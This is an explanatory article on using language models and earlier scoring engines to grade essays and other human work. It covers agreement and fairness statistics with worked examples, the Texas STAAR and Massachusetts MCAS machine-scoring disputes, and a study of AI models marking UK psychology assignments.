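# Language models as evaluators of human performance at work and school

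## What it means for a language model to score a person

Automated scoring is the use of software to mark work that has no single right answer, such as an essay, a spoken reply or a recorded lesson. *Digital Module 18* (Lottridge, Burkhardt and Boyer, 2025), a teaching module for the testing profession, describes it as "mimicking human scoring" and attributes its spread to speed and cost. For most of its history the practice belonged to testing organizations, because a scoring engine needed a set of essays people had already marked. Large language models, which reached the general public with ChatGPT in late 2022, removed that requirement. Anyone who can write down what a good answer looks like can now ask a model for a score. Schools do so for essays and assignments, and employers for job interviews, customer calls and yearly work results.

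A language model's score can determine a person's grade, place on a shortlist or bonus. How much people can rely on the score depends on whether it measures the intended skill, whether the same work would get the same score again, whether the model applies the same standard to different groups of people, and what happens to people when someone acts on the score.

### From a piece of work to a mark

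Suppose a school wants essays marked for skill in argument, in three bands. The work must first be in a form that software can process. A typed essay needs no preparation. Speech usually goes through speech recognition, and a scorer that works from text misses whatever the transcript drops or garbles, such as a hesitation, a tone of voice or a word in an unfamiliar accent. In *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), ETS, the American testing company that runs the TOEFL and the GRE, recommends a filter at this stage to catch blank, off-topic or canned answers and recordings with poor audio, and route them for separate handling.

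The next element is the rubric, the written criteria for each score. Rubrics differ greatly in how much they leave to the scorer's judgment. In one of ETS's examples, a response earns the top score of five if it is well articulated and conveys its meaning clearly. In another, a response earns one point for each accurate piece of evidence, up to two points.

The instruction is the text that tells a language model how to score. It usually contains the rubric, the essay question and the required answer format, and it may include a few marked essays as examples. Two teachers with the same rubric can write quite different instructions, and the scores may differ as a result.

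The model may output a single number, a number for each criterion, or a number with a paragraph of reasons. Models normally generate text with some randomness, so a second run on the same essay can put it in a different score band. The reasons are also generated text, and they may not describe how the model arrived at the number.

Last, a rule turns the output into a mark, a rank or a flag. For tests, ETS describes arrangements in which the machine's score stands alone, is averaged with a human rating, or serves as a check, so that a large gap between the two sends the essay to another person. The British company No More Marking instead ranks pieces by combining many judgements about which of two is better. *The black box of AI assessment*, by Christodoulou and Wheadon, explains that AI does about 90% of the company's judging and people do 10%, enough for people to look at every piece twice.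 An employer might use a cruder rule and flag everyone below some cut-off. The choice of rule matters because a small error in the output that is harmless in an average of many tasks can put a person on the wrong side of a cut-off.

### Three kinds of system

Ellis Page, at the University of Connecticut, began Project Essay Grade, the first notable essay-grading program, in December 1964. He coined the word "trin" for something of intrinsic interest to a human judge, such as apt word choice, and "prox" for something a computer can count that correlates with a trin, such as the share of uncommon words. His *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967) reports a trial on 272 school essays, each marked by at least four teachers. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, a program counted 30 features, and a statistical regression found the weights that best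 predicted the teachers' marks. The best single predictor was the variation in word length within an essay, with a correlation of .53, compared with .32 for essay length and .71 for all 30 features together. Page then set the weights using half of the essays and had the program grade the other half. Under the heading "Which One is the Computer?", he printed the correlations between each pair of the five judges (four teachers and the computer), which ranged from .44 to .61.

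Page then shelved the project because students still wrote by hand and the personal computer did not exist. "The technology was not there", he told Education Week in 1995. By then, large tests were adding essays and paying two people to read each one. Engines such as ETS's e-rater followed, with more refined linguistic features but the same basic design. Researchers turned to language models such as BERT from about 2019, and to general chat models after 2022. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces this history and collects 65 studies of the newest stage, nearly all from 2024 and 2025.

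All three designs remain in use.

- **Feature-based engines** work as Page's did. Developers choose measurable properties of the text, and a statistical fit to human scores sets their weights. In one engine that ETS describes there are only ten features, and anyone can inspect what each contributes.
- **Fine-tuned scorers** are language models with further training on human-scored work. Nobody chooses the features; the training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores come close to the human ones.
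- **Prompted models** are general language models that score by instruction alone. They need no stock of marked essays, though users may supply a few.

These roles differ in how people set a model up, and one model can serve in two of them. A 2026 study of 1,768 essays by third- and fourth-graders, listed in Measurement Inc.'s *Research & Expertise*, compared a feature-based engine with two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one prompted and one fine-tuned.

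The designs differ in how their scores relate to human judgment. An engine typically doesn't compare a response with the rubric, as human raters are supposed to do. Instead, as the Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* explains, it uses human scores to find the features and weights that best reproduce those scores. A fine-tuned scorer also learns from human scores, so both can absorb the habits of the raters behind their training data. A prompted model does receive the rubric, but its tendencies come from a vast body of general text and later training that the school or employer never sees. *Principles of AI use in marking*, from England's exam regulator, Ofqual, describes current models as black boxes whose particular outputs even experts find hard to explain.

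### Validity, and why agreement is only part of it

A score's construct is the ability or quality it is supposed to measure, which in the school's case is skill in argument. Validity is how well evidence supports interpreting and using the score as intended. Consistency is whether the same work gets the same score across repeated runs, wordings of the instruction and versions of the model. Fairness here means that people of equal skill get equal scores whatever their dialect, first language or demographic group. A construct-irrelevant feature is anything that affects a score but isn't part of the construct, such as a name, an accent or the length of the work.

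It is easy to produce scores that are consistent but not valid. Christodoulou and Wheadon imagine an AI that measures only the length of essays. It would return the same result every time, but that result would be worthless as a judgment of the writing. A less obvious failure is a score that covers only a small part of the skill being assessed. A teacher can learn something true about a pupil's writing from a ten-word spelling test, but not very much.

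Most published evidence on automated scoring consists of agreement with human raters. If trained people apply a sensible rubric carefully, a machine whose scores differ greatly from theirs is probably measuring something else. But agreement is much weaker evidence that the machine is measuring the same thing they are.

Human raters may share a bias. If they all mark down an unfamiliar dialect, a machine that marks it down equally will agree with them perfectly, and a machine without the bias will look worse. Raters are also often inconsistent. In an ETS example with five short-answer questions, agreement between two humans ranged from 0.53 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* adds that agreement statistics cannot establish the amount or type of inaccuracy in the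 ratings.

A machine can also reach the same score as a human rater for different reasons, as Page's early work shows. In 1966, 32 English teachers rated 256 essays on five traits, including creativity, with eight ratings for each essay. The same 30 counts of features such as commas and word lengths predicted the pooled creativity ratings with a correlation of .71. Page considered this a success, and it did succeed as prediction, but by his own account the programs largely ignored order and sequence. Shuffling an essay's sentences would have left nearly all of the counts unchanged, even though the essay would no longer have been creative. The scores agreed because the counts happened to correlate with quality in ordinary essays by students who were not trying to fool a computer. Anyone who learns to produce the counts without the quality can get a high score.

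Modern models process word order and capture far more of the text, so this objection applies less to them. But it is still unclear what their agreement with human raters measures. *Argumentative essay assessment with LLMs* (Favero, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 studies of language models that score argumentative essays and sorted the 82 traits on which the essays had scores. Most traits concerned rhetoric and language, and few concerned the logical strength of the reasoning or the handling of opposing views. If a model matched human raters on every common trait in these datasets, we still wouldn't know whether it can tell a good argument from a fluent one.

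*A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012), the standard reference in the field, lists several criteria alongside agreement with human scores: whether the system suits the purpose of the test, how its scores relate to independent measures, how well it carries over to new tasks, and how its use affects test takers. Christodoulou and Wheadon, who sell the system they describe, report that their AI judges agree with human judges on which of two pieces is better 82–83% of the time, while two humans agree about 85% of the time. They also report that the AI scores rise with pupils' age along the expected curve. The agreement figure is impressive, but the age curve is weaker evidence, because older children also write more and a program that counted words might well produce a similar curve.

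### Two formulas and ten essays

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of pieces on which human and machine give the same score, or scores at most one band apart. Both figures flatter a machine when the scale is short, because there is little room to be wrong. Researchers therefore prefer quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects for chance and counts large disagreements more heavily:

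QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) ÷ (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of pieces to which the human gave band i and the machine band j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the two sets of scores were independent. The weight wᵢⱼ is the squared distance between the bands, so a disagreement of two bands counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. QWK is one minus the ratio of the average squared disagreement to the average expected by chance. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

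The standardized mean difference (SMD) looks for a severity offset, a steady tendency to score higher or lower than people do:

SMD = (average machine score − average human score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Some analyses use the standard deviation of the human scores alone, and others use a pooled figure for both sets of scores. The calculation below uses the standard deviation of the human scores.

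Suppose a teacher and two automated scorers each sort the same ten essays into three bands. The first scorer is mostly accurate but a little lenient. The second puts every essay in the middle band.

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lenient scorer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
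| Constant scorer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The lenient scorer matches the teacher except on essays 3 and 7, which it scores one band higher, so the average squared disagreement is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. The chance figure is the average squared difference over all hundred pairings of one of the teacher's ten scores with one of the scorer's ten, which is 1.2. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.83. The scorer's average is 2.2 and the teacher's is 2.0. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the teacher's scores, 0.77, gives an SMD of about 0.26.

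The constant scorer is never off by more than one band, so a vendor could truthfully advertise 100% agreement within one band. Its average score also equals the teacher's, so its SMD is zero. But it is off by one band on six essays, which gives an average squared disagreement of 0.6. Because its scores never vary, pairing them at random with the teacher's also gives 0.6, and QWK is 1 − 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 0. Of the three statistics, only QWK shows that the scores contain no information about any essay.

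### The customary thresholds

Williamson, Xi and Breyer gave the profession its rules of thumb. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, restate the main ones:

- QWK between machine and human of at least 0.70;
- a drop of less than 0.10 from the QWK between two humans;
- an SMD below 0.15.

The customary limit on the SMD is stricter for each subgroup of test takers, at 0.10, though ETS's guidance allows "0.10 or 0.15". The lenient scorer above would pass on QWK but fail on SMD, although ten essays are far too few for a real evaluation. These measures are in everyday use. For example, the Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, on that state's school tests, includes exact agreement, QWK and SMD among its evaluation metrics.

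The 0.70 threshold is lower than it may sound. Casabianca and colleagues explain that it was chosen because a correlation of that size accounts for roughly half of the variance in scores. The other half is error, which may be tolerable for one task among thirty but is much harder to defend when a single essay decides a grade.

ETS has since added to the 2012 thresholds without discarding them. Its newer statistic is the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), which compares the machine's score with a "true score", the average that a response would get from all possible trained raters:

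PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error of the machine's score against the true score) ÷ (variance of the true score)

With PRMSE, noise in the human ratings no longer lowers the figure, but someone must pay for two or more human ratings on a sample of responses. In the 2021 guidance, a PRMSE above 0.95 means that machine and human scores are interchangeable for most purposes, and one below 0.70 is very limited evidence that the machine measures the skill. Between the two, ETS asks evaluators to weigh the stakes, the role of the machine's score in the final result and the other evidence of validity. It treats all such numbers as checkpoints and does not use them to pass or fail a system automatically. The choice of statistic can reverse a verdict. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test item that was comfortably acceptable under the 2012 rules, with a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01, but had a PRMSE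 of 0.25, far below the 0.70 threshold.

Prompted models have no typical QWK to compare with these limits. The values that Li and colleagues gathered ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Most of the models were versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which have since been superseded, but QWK also varied within studies, between essay questions and instructions, so a figure from one setting may not hold in another.

### Three tests of fairness

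A scorer can meet every overall threshold and still score one group unfairly, particularly a small group whose errors barely affect the overall results. WestEd's *Machines Imitating Humans* therefore calls for reporting agreement and standardized mean difference (SMD) separately for each student group, with a large enough sample of each. But fairness can be defined in more than one way, and Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019) argue in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* that total fairness may not be achievable, because different definitions may need different solutions.

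**Average score gaps.** The crudest test compares the machine's average score for one group with its average for another. A gap alone doesn't prove that the scorer is biased, because it may reflect a real difference in skill, perhaps after years of unequal schooling. A biased scorer can also show no gap if the group it marks down writes better. The more common version compares the machine's average with the human average within each group. Suppose that essays 3, 6, 7, 9 and 10 in the example came from writers with one first language and the rest from writers with another. The teacher's averages are 2.2 and 1.8, a gap of 0.4. The lenient scorer's are 2.6 and 1.8, so it doubles the gap, and all of its leniency goes to the first group. This version of the test would detect that problem, but it would miss any bias that the human raters share, as well as a scorer that marks a group's weak writers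 up and its strong writers down by equal amounts.

**Gaps between people whom humans scored equally.** Here the evaluator takes everyone the raters placed in one band, such as band 2, and checks whether the machine scores the groups alike within it. This should remove real differences in skill and reveal errors that cancel out across the whole scale. In the example, the lenient scorer gives the first group's band-2 essays an average of 2.5 and the second group's 2.0. However, this test depends even more on the human scores. If raters habitually put strong essays from one group in band 2, the machine can pass by doing the same. Random error in the human scores also causes a problem. If one group writes better on average, its band-2 essays are more likely to be band-3 essays that raters happened to score too low, so even a perfectly accurate machine would show a gap. ETS therefore suggests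 that it may be better to compare people with equal *true* scores, using methods from 2021 that are still too new to have settled thresholds.

In a **counterfactual test**, the evaluator scores two versions of the same work that differ only in something that should not matter, such as the name at the top. Any systematic difference in the scores comes from the evaluator, and the test requires no human ratings. When the output is a yes or no, as on a call-centre checklist, the usual summary is the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the judgment changes. The flip rate needs a baseline because a model may also change its answer when it scores identical work again. If it does so 4% of the time, a flip rate of 5% after a change of name is mostly inconsistency.

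The method covers only the features that someone thought to vary. Dialect is harder to vary than a name because it affects grammar, vocabulary and rhythm at once, and an essay rewritten in another dialect may also differ from the original in clarity. The method also doesn't show why scores differ. *Racist, Robotic, and Random* (Furze, 2024) discusses whether AI grades that shifted with a student's taste in music did so because the model had inferred the student's race or because it had picked up some link between classical music and good marks. Both reasons are unrelated to what the grade should measure, but they call for different repairs, and only the first predicts that the same student would lose marks because of a surname.

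## Texas and Massachusetts: state tests scored by machine

Texas has used software to score most written answers on its state school tests since December 2023. Students take the tests, called the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), from third grade through high school, and the results count towards a public A–F rating for every school. Massachusetts uses a similar system for essays. Both states have raised scores after people reread the answers. The cause in Massachusetts was an acknowledged malfunction, but Texas and many of its school districts still disagree about whether the software is at fault.

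Texas turned to software because its redesigned tests produced far more writing to mark. Since the 2022–23 school year, state law has limited multiple-choice questions to 75% of the points on a test. The 2024 tests produced about 15.8 million written answers, according to the Fifteenth Court of Appeals in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), and the state has 21 days to grade and report them. The Texas Education Agency, which runs the tests, estimated that marking everything by hand would take four to five times as many scorers and cost an extra $15–20 million a year. An agency representative told The Austin Chronicle that Texas hired almost 10,000 fewer scorers in 2024 than in 2023, with a net saving of about $9.8 million.

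### How an answer gets its score

For each question, the Texas Education Agency trains the scoring engine on human-scored answers (about 3,000, according to the agency). Its contractor, Cambium Assessment, then runs every English-language answer through the engine, while people score all the Spanish-language answers. Under the agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), at least a quarter of answers also go to human scorers, and for those answers the human score is final.

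Human scorers receive a random sample of about 10% of answers. They also receive unusual answers, such as those with many words that never appeared in the training answers, or very short essays that the engine gave more than the minimum score. The rest are answers for which the engine's score has the lowest estimated chance of matching a human's, often because they fall on the border between two scores. In total, human scorers received 28% of 9.7 million answers on the spring 2024 reading tests, according to the Texas Education Agency's technical report.

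Human scorers mostly replace the engine's scores on the answers it handles worst. Press accounts usually describe this as human review of a quarter of the scores, which can sound like a general check of the engine's work. Only the random tenth shows how well the engine scores ordinary answers. Cambium also uses that sample for training. A few days after testing ended in 2024, it retrained the engine on part of the sample so that the scores would reflect how students had written that spring, then rescored every answer.

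Fixed rules give some essays a zero without a human reading them. The rules catch essays that are blank, amount to "I don't know", contain fewer than nine words, are mostly in Spanish, or consist mainly of repeated text or text copied from the reading passage. In spring 2024 they applied to about 10% of essays, and to nearly 16% in third grade. A dispute over a zero may therefore be about a word count or a copying threshold rather than how the engine scores writing.

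### What kind of model Texas uses

The agency has consistently distinguished its engine from chatbots, telling the Chronicle, "It's not 'AI' such as ChatGPT". However, an agency spokesperson quoted in The Gatesville Messenger's *Texas will use computers to grade written answers on STAAR exams* allowed that parts of the engine could count as AI, though not generative AI. By contrast, a company profile of Cambium from the software trade association SIIA, *Empowering Educators with Innovative AI-Based Assessment Solutions* (2023), advertises Cambium's essay scoring as "state-of-the-art artificial intelligence".

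According to the 2024 technical report, the engine uses measures of writing quality, such as grammar, spelling, paragraphing and sentence variety, and features related to the meaning of the answer. For essays, it copies the human scoring procedure, in which two readers score separately and the state adds their scores. Each reader gives up to three points for ideas and two for conventions (grammar, spelling and punctuation), so the maximum is ten. One model is trained to predict the first reader's score and another the second's. Each model produces a probability for every possible score, and the software picks the most probable total. Suppose the first model gives an essay a 50% chance of a 1 for ideas and a 50% chance of a 2, while the second gives 60% to a 1 and 40% to a 2. The totals 2, 3 and 4 then have probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, so the essay gets a 3 for ideas.

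So the agency is right that the engine isn't generative. It outputs a score, and it learned from human scores for the particular question. It is less certain whether the engine includes a language model. The agency calls the first of the two models "the classical model", which suggests a feature-based engine, but its description of the engine doesn't give the second model's type. An earlier paper by Cambium researchers, *Automated essay scoring using efficient transformer-based language models* (2021), describes scorers built from the same family of neural networks as ChatGPT. The second model could plausibly be a fine-tuned scorer of that kind, but the paper doesn't establish what Texas uses.

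Another of the agency's distinctions is weaker. Officials told The Texas Tribune (2024) that the engine would not "learn" from one response to the next. This is true, but a chatbot's internal numbers also stay the same from one conversation to the next. Both change when the developer retrains them, as Cambium did with the STAAR engine that spring. The technical report uses "programmed" where the 2023 process document used "trained", and even refers to "programmed human raters".

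### How closely the engine matched human readers

In the random sample from spring 2024, excluding answers that got automatic zeros, agreement between engine and human essay scores, measured by QWK, ranged from 0.81 to 0.92 depending on the grade and trait. The customary minimum is 0.70. Average scores were also close, and in seven of the eight grades the engine gave slightly higher scores for ideas than people did, which counts against the claim that it marks everyone down.

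The engine and human readers agreed less closely on individual essays. The engine's ideas score, out of six, matched the human score on 49–59% of essays and differed by two or more points on 7–13%. Human readers also disagree with each other. Two people scoring ideas from 0 to 3 gave the same score on 60–69% of essays, and each of the engine's two models matched a reader about as often or slightly more often.

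### The rescoring record

A parent or a school district can ask for a person to reread a written answer. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that requests on the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The state raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026. The engine had given 58% of the original scores, and people had given the other 42%.

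The 2024 figure may not be comparable with the later ones. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that the Dallas district alone requested review of more than 4,600 answers in 2024, more than the supposed statewide total. The two counts may cover different subjects or test dates. The growth since then is still very large, and Allison Matney of the Texas Center for School Accountability attributes it to superintendents telling one another that the process exists and is worth using.

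Dallas had good reason to recommend rescoring. In 2025, 35% of the 5,420 tests the district submitted received higher scores, compared with about 43% of the answers it submitted in 2024. Alpine, a West Texas district of about 900 students, submitted 79 tests, and roughly 37% received higher scores. Statewide, scores had changed on nearly 6,200 of the 21,600 tests submitted by July 2025, or 28%. In 2026, the share was about 21%. Districts may have submitted their most promising cases first, which could explain the fall, but by then the state had also begun to rescore some borderline essays automatically, which would have removed some good candidates.

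### Why a rescoring rate is not an error rate

The engine may get far fewer than a fifth or a third of all essays wrong, because districts choose which essays to submit for rescoring. The agency charges $50 for each request unless the score changes, so a sensible district submits essays that look better than their scores, particularly those of students just short of a pass.

Scores also can't fall on review, so the public sees only the disagreements that raise a score. In the 2024 random sample, the engine and the human readers gave different ideas scores to nearly half of the essays. If the human score was higher in about half of those cases, rereading a random set of essays under the Texas rule would raise the ideas score on about a fifth to a quarter of them, even if the engine had no tendency to score low. The statewide rates of 28% and 21% aren't far from that. The match is only rough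 because the requests also include short answers, on which the engine and human readers agree more often.

The appeals court said of the districts' evidence that a rescore can show that the engine and a person disagreed, but not which of them was correct. To find out, several trained readers would have to mark the same essay without knowing its earlier scores.

The split between machine and human scores in 2026 is the easiest figure to misread. It may seem to show that the engine makes more mistakes than people, since it gave 58% of the scores that went up. But it also gives most of the scores in the first place, about 72% of them in spring 2024. To compare the two, one needs to know how many requests concerned each kind of scorer, and Menchaca's figures don't include that. If we treat the 13,300 increases as exact, about 7,700 were to engine scores and 5,600 to human ones. The rates then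 depend entirely on the missing number:

| If the engine had scored this share of the 64,489 requests | Engine scores raised | Human scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 17% | 31% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 40% | 30% | 14% |

The comparison would be unfair even with the missing number, because the agency sends its human scorers the borderline answers, which any two readers are most likely to score differently.

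The agency's preferred statistic, by contrast, may understate scoring errors. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), a republished version of the Tribune report, adds that more than 3.2 million students took the reading tests in spring 2026 and that scores changed on fewer than 0.5% of their written answers. Nobody asked for a review of most of the answers, so the figure includes only the errors that reviews corrected, and an unknown number of wrong scores may remain.

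Dallas's third-grade results are harder to attribute to selection and chance. The district submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring in 2025, and 85% received higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases the increase was four points or more on the ten-point scale. Statewide, about 70% of third-grade submissions rose. The rubric may explain some of the size of these increases, because an essay that gets a zero for ideas automatically gets a zero for conventions too. If a reviewer gives each a 1, and the state doubles the reviewer's scores as it does for an expert reader, the total rises from 0 to 4. But this rule doesn't explain why so many third-grade scores rose. In 2024 the engine scored third-graders' conventions lower than people did, but by an average of only 0.15 points out of four. Without knowing whether the engine or people first scored the Dallas tests, it isn't possible to blame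 either.

### What a few points can change

At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, the district submitted 59 students' tests for rescoring in 2025, and 22 scores rose. Seven students went from failing English to passing it. Some of them avoided a remedial class, one kept a place in a basketball period, and another gained room for an advanced course. The results arrived weeks after the school year had ended. The principal, Ben Jones, doubted that parents at the school, most of whom have low incomes, would have risked $50 on a rescore if the district had not taken that risk for them.

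Scores also count toward the ratings of schools and districts. In Arlington, 38 campuses received higher scores in December 2025 after a rescoring, and some schools' ratings rose by a whole letter, such as from F to D. Five failing years in a row at one campus can lead to sanctions against the district, including a state takeover. The Chronicle reports that the state took over four districts between October 2025 and May 2026 because of low STAAR results. Nothing in the rescoring record shows that machine scoring caused any of these takeovers. Alpine's superintendent, Michelle Rinehart, complained that the rating system treats each score as exact, when a second reader might well have given a different one.

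Errors in simpler kinds of marking can have the same effect. In September 2026 The Texas Tribune reported that an annual review by the agency had given extra credit to about 27,200 students for very short typed answers, such as a single word. The scoring engine had not marked these answers. Experts had decided that "ferst", for example, might deserve credit where the expected answer was "first". Nine campuses and five districts got better ratings as a result. The number of students who gained credit was about twice the number of scores raised through that year's rescoring requests, and no one had to request the review or pay for it.

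Since December 2025, Texas has also rescored essays without a request when a student's total is within one point of the next performance level, as the Texas Education Agency told districts in January 2026. A 2025 law, House Bill 8, requires such rescoring to be done by hand from the 2027–28 school year, when a new test will replace STAAR. The policy assigns human readers to these borderline cases, but it doesn't help a student who is three points short because the essay was scored four points too low.

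### The districts' case and the agency's defence

Districts became suspicious after the first machine-scored tests in December 2023, when superintendents noticed many more zeros on written answers than before. The agency gave other explanations for the increase. Many students who take the December tests are retaking them, and NBC DFW's *Superintendents question automated grading system* reports that officials said a new rubric gave more zeros whether a person or a machine applied it.

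In August 2024 five Texas districts sued to stop the state from publishing school ratings based on that year's tests, and 28 more joined them. They argued, among other things, that automated scoring had made the results unreliable. A trial judge blocked the ratings, but the Fifteenth Court of Appeals reversed the decision in July 2025. Andrew Ho, a Harvard testing expert who sits on the committee that advises Texas on its tests, testified for the state that the engine did better than a second human reader would, and he blamed the low scores on a real decline in achievement. The districts called administrators who could not explain some of the results, including an eight-point drop in fifth-grade science. The agency pointed out that those children had been in first grade when schools closed for the pandemic. The appeals court held that the question required expert evidence and that the districts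 had brought none.

The ruling offers limited support for the engine because the judges were deciding whether the districts had enough evidence to overcome the education commissioner's immunity from suit. An untested claim can fail at that stage because no witness supports it. Still, the agency's case is better documented than the districts'. Its 2024 comparison covers hundreds of thousands of randomly chosen answers, whereas the districts relied on surprising results with several possible causes.

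The districts alleged that automated grading disproportionately affected Black students, according to the Defender Network, a Black news outlet in Texas. In the random sample, the engine's average essay scores for Black students were within 0.03 standard deviations of the human averages, and the differences for white and Latino students were similar. This is evidence that the engine didn't add a bias of its own. However, a bias it shared with the human readers would not show up in this comparison, and the group figures don't cover the automatic zeros.

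The dispute extends to students who are still learning English. They take a separate yearly test, the Texas English Language Proficiency Assessment System (TELPAS), which covers speaking as well as writing. The Texas Tribune reported that scores had been low since a redesign introduced computer scoring. The timing gives districts a reason to suspect the software, but the test changed along with the scoring, so either or both could explain the drop. A fair check would be to have people score a random sample of the same answers. On STAAR essays, the engine agreed with people about as well for English learners as for other groups, with a QWK of 0.82 for conventions and 0.87 for ideas. Those results cover written answers on a different test and don't show how well a machine scores a child's accented speech.

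### The Massachusetts error

Massachusetts scores essays on the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS) in a similar way. In grades 3–8, a machine gives the first score and people check 10% of the essays, while every tenth-grade essay gets one score from a machine and one from a person, according to *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* from the state's education department (DESE).

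In mid-July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed preliminary scores that didn't fit the students' essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, reread three of the essays. Two scores were off, one by one point and the other by two. The third essay had received a zero out of seven, and Crocker-Roberge gave it a six. The district told the state, and the testing contractor, Cognia, traced the problem to what the state education department called a temporary technical issue. Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* that the issue had affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, in 145 districts. The department described this as one or two students per district on average, but its totals come to nearly ten essays per district. Cognia rescored the essays, and the department said the problem was resolved in early August,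 before families received their full reports.

The routine check could have missed the fault because it affected fewer than one in 500 scores. If the faulty scores were spread evenly, a 10% check would have included about 140 of them among some 75,000 essays. Ordinary disagreement between machine and human could easily produce thousands of mismatches in a sample that size, and 140 more would barely change the average. A check designed to measure overall agreement is poor at finding a rare fault, even one that lowers a child's score by six points out of seven. A search for extreme gaps, such as a zero from the engine and a six from a person, would have had a better chance of finding it.

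In both states, the scores came into question because someone at a school read the essay next to its score. One complaint from Lowell led to corrections across Massachusetts, including for students whose own teachers had noticed nothing, because Cognia could search for every essay the fault had affected. In Texas, a successful request normally helps only the student whose essay the district sent in. Ordinary disagreement about an essay can't be found by searching the software, only by having more people read more essays.

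Many other states have used this kind of scoring. *STAAR and AI*, from ESC Region 13, a service centre for Texas schools, puts the number at more than 21, including California, Florida and Colorado. That count includes past use, so the number in 2026 may be different. Cambium delivers tests in 26 states and jurisdictions, according to its own 2023 figures, but not all of those tests include essays for its engine to score.

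## University assignments: how far models and markers agree

Texas trains its scoring engine on about 3,000 marked answers to each question. University departments rarely have nearly that many, and they often change the question the next year, so a lecturer who wants help with marking will usually prompt a model instead. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested how well this works on 761 psychology assignments from three English universities. Cambridge supplied 133 exam essays, Manchester Metropolitan 456 pieces of coursework and Nottingham 172. University staff had already marked them all for the students' degrees. On the British scale, a mark of 70 or more is a First, 60–69 an upper second (2:1), 50–59 a lower second (2:2) and 40–49 a Third.

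In March 2026 the researchers had three models mark the assignments: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all of which have since been superseded. The models saw no marked examples. The researchers first used a fifth of the assignments to try out 27 instructions, which combined three choices:

- no rubric, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the university's full rubric;
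- no information about usual marks, the share of earlier work in each degree class, or those shares plus a warning that language models overuse the middle of the scale;
- a request for a mark outright, for a judgement on each criterion first, or for a degree class first.

They then took the instruction that had given each model the smallest errors overall and compared the model's marks with the staff's on the other 608 assignments.

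### Agreement at three universities

The table shows how closely machine marks agree with staff marks, measured by QWK. The last column is for a combined mark, which averages the three models' marks and gives more weight to the more accurate models.

| University | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | Combined mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
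| Manchester Met | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

None of these figures reaches the customary threshold of 0.70. GPT-5.4 did best at Cambridge and worst at the other two universities, so the Cambridge results would have led a department in Manchester to choose a poor model.

The University of Cambridge announced the project's results in *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), reporting that the models matched the staff's degree class around half the time. They matched on 55–62% of the Cambridge essays and 34–37% of the Manchester Met work. Giving every assignment a 2:1 without reading it would have matched on 53% and 36%. The models' marks do contain information, since uniform marks would have a QWK of zero, but that information adds little to agreement on degree class.

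The main reason is that all three models' marks clustered towards the low 60s. When staff marks for two assignments differed by ten, the machine marks typically differed by only two and a half or three. The combined mark was close for work that staff had placed between 60 and 64, but on average it was almost 12 marks too high for work below 50 and almost 12 too low for Firsts. *Large Language Models in Student Assessment* (Lundgren, 2024) found that GPT-4 gave 60 master's essays a narrower range of grades than human graders did. *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) found the same compression when GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant marked 50 first-year bioscience essays.

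### Why one university's result doesn't carry over

Differences in the marks that universities award explain a little of the variation in agreement between them. The models do best on work in the 60s, so agreement is better at a university that awards many marks in that range. The combined mark was off from the staff's marks by an average of 5.2 marks at Cambridge and 8.3 at Manchester Met. Corsi and colleagues calculated that only 0.4 marks of this 3.1-mark gap would disappear if both universities had the same mix of degree classes. The rest arose because the models were further from the staff's marks at Manchester Met on work of the same class. In the 60s, for example, they were off by 5.4 marks at Manchester Met and 2.4 at Cambridge.

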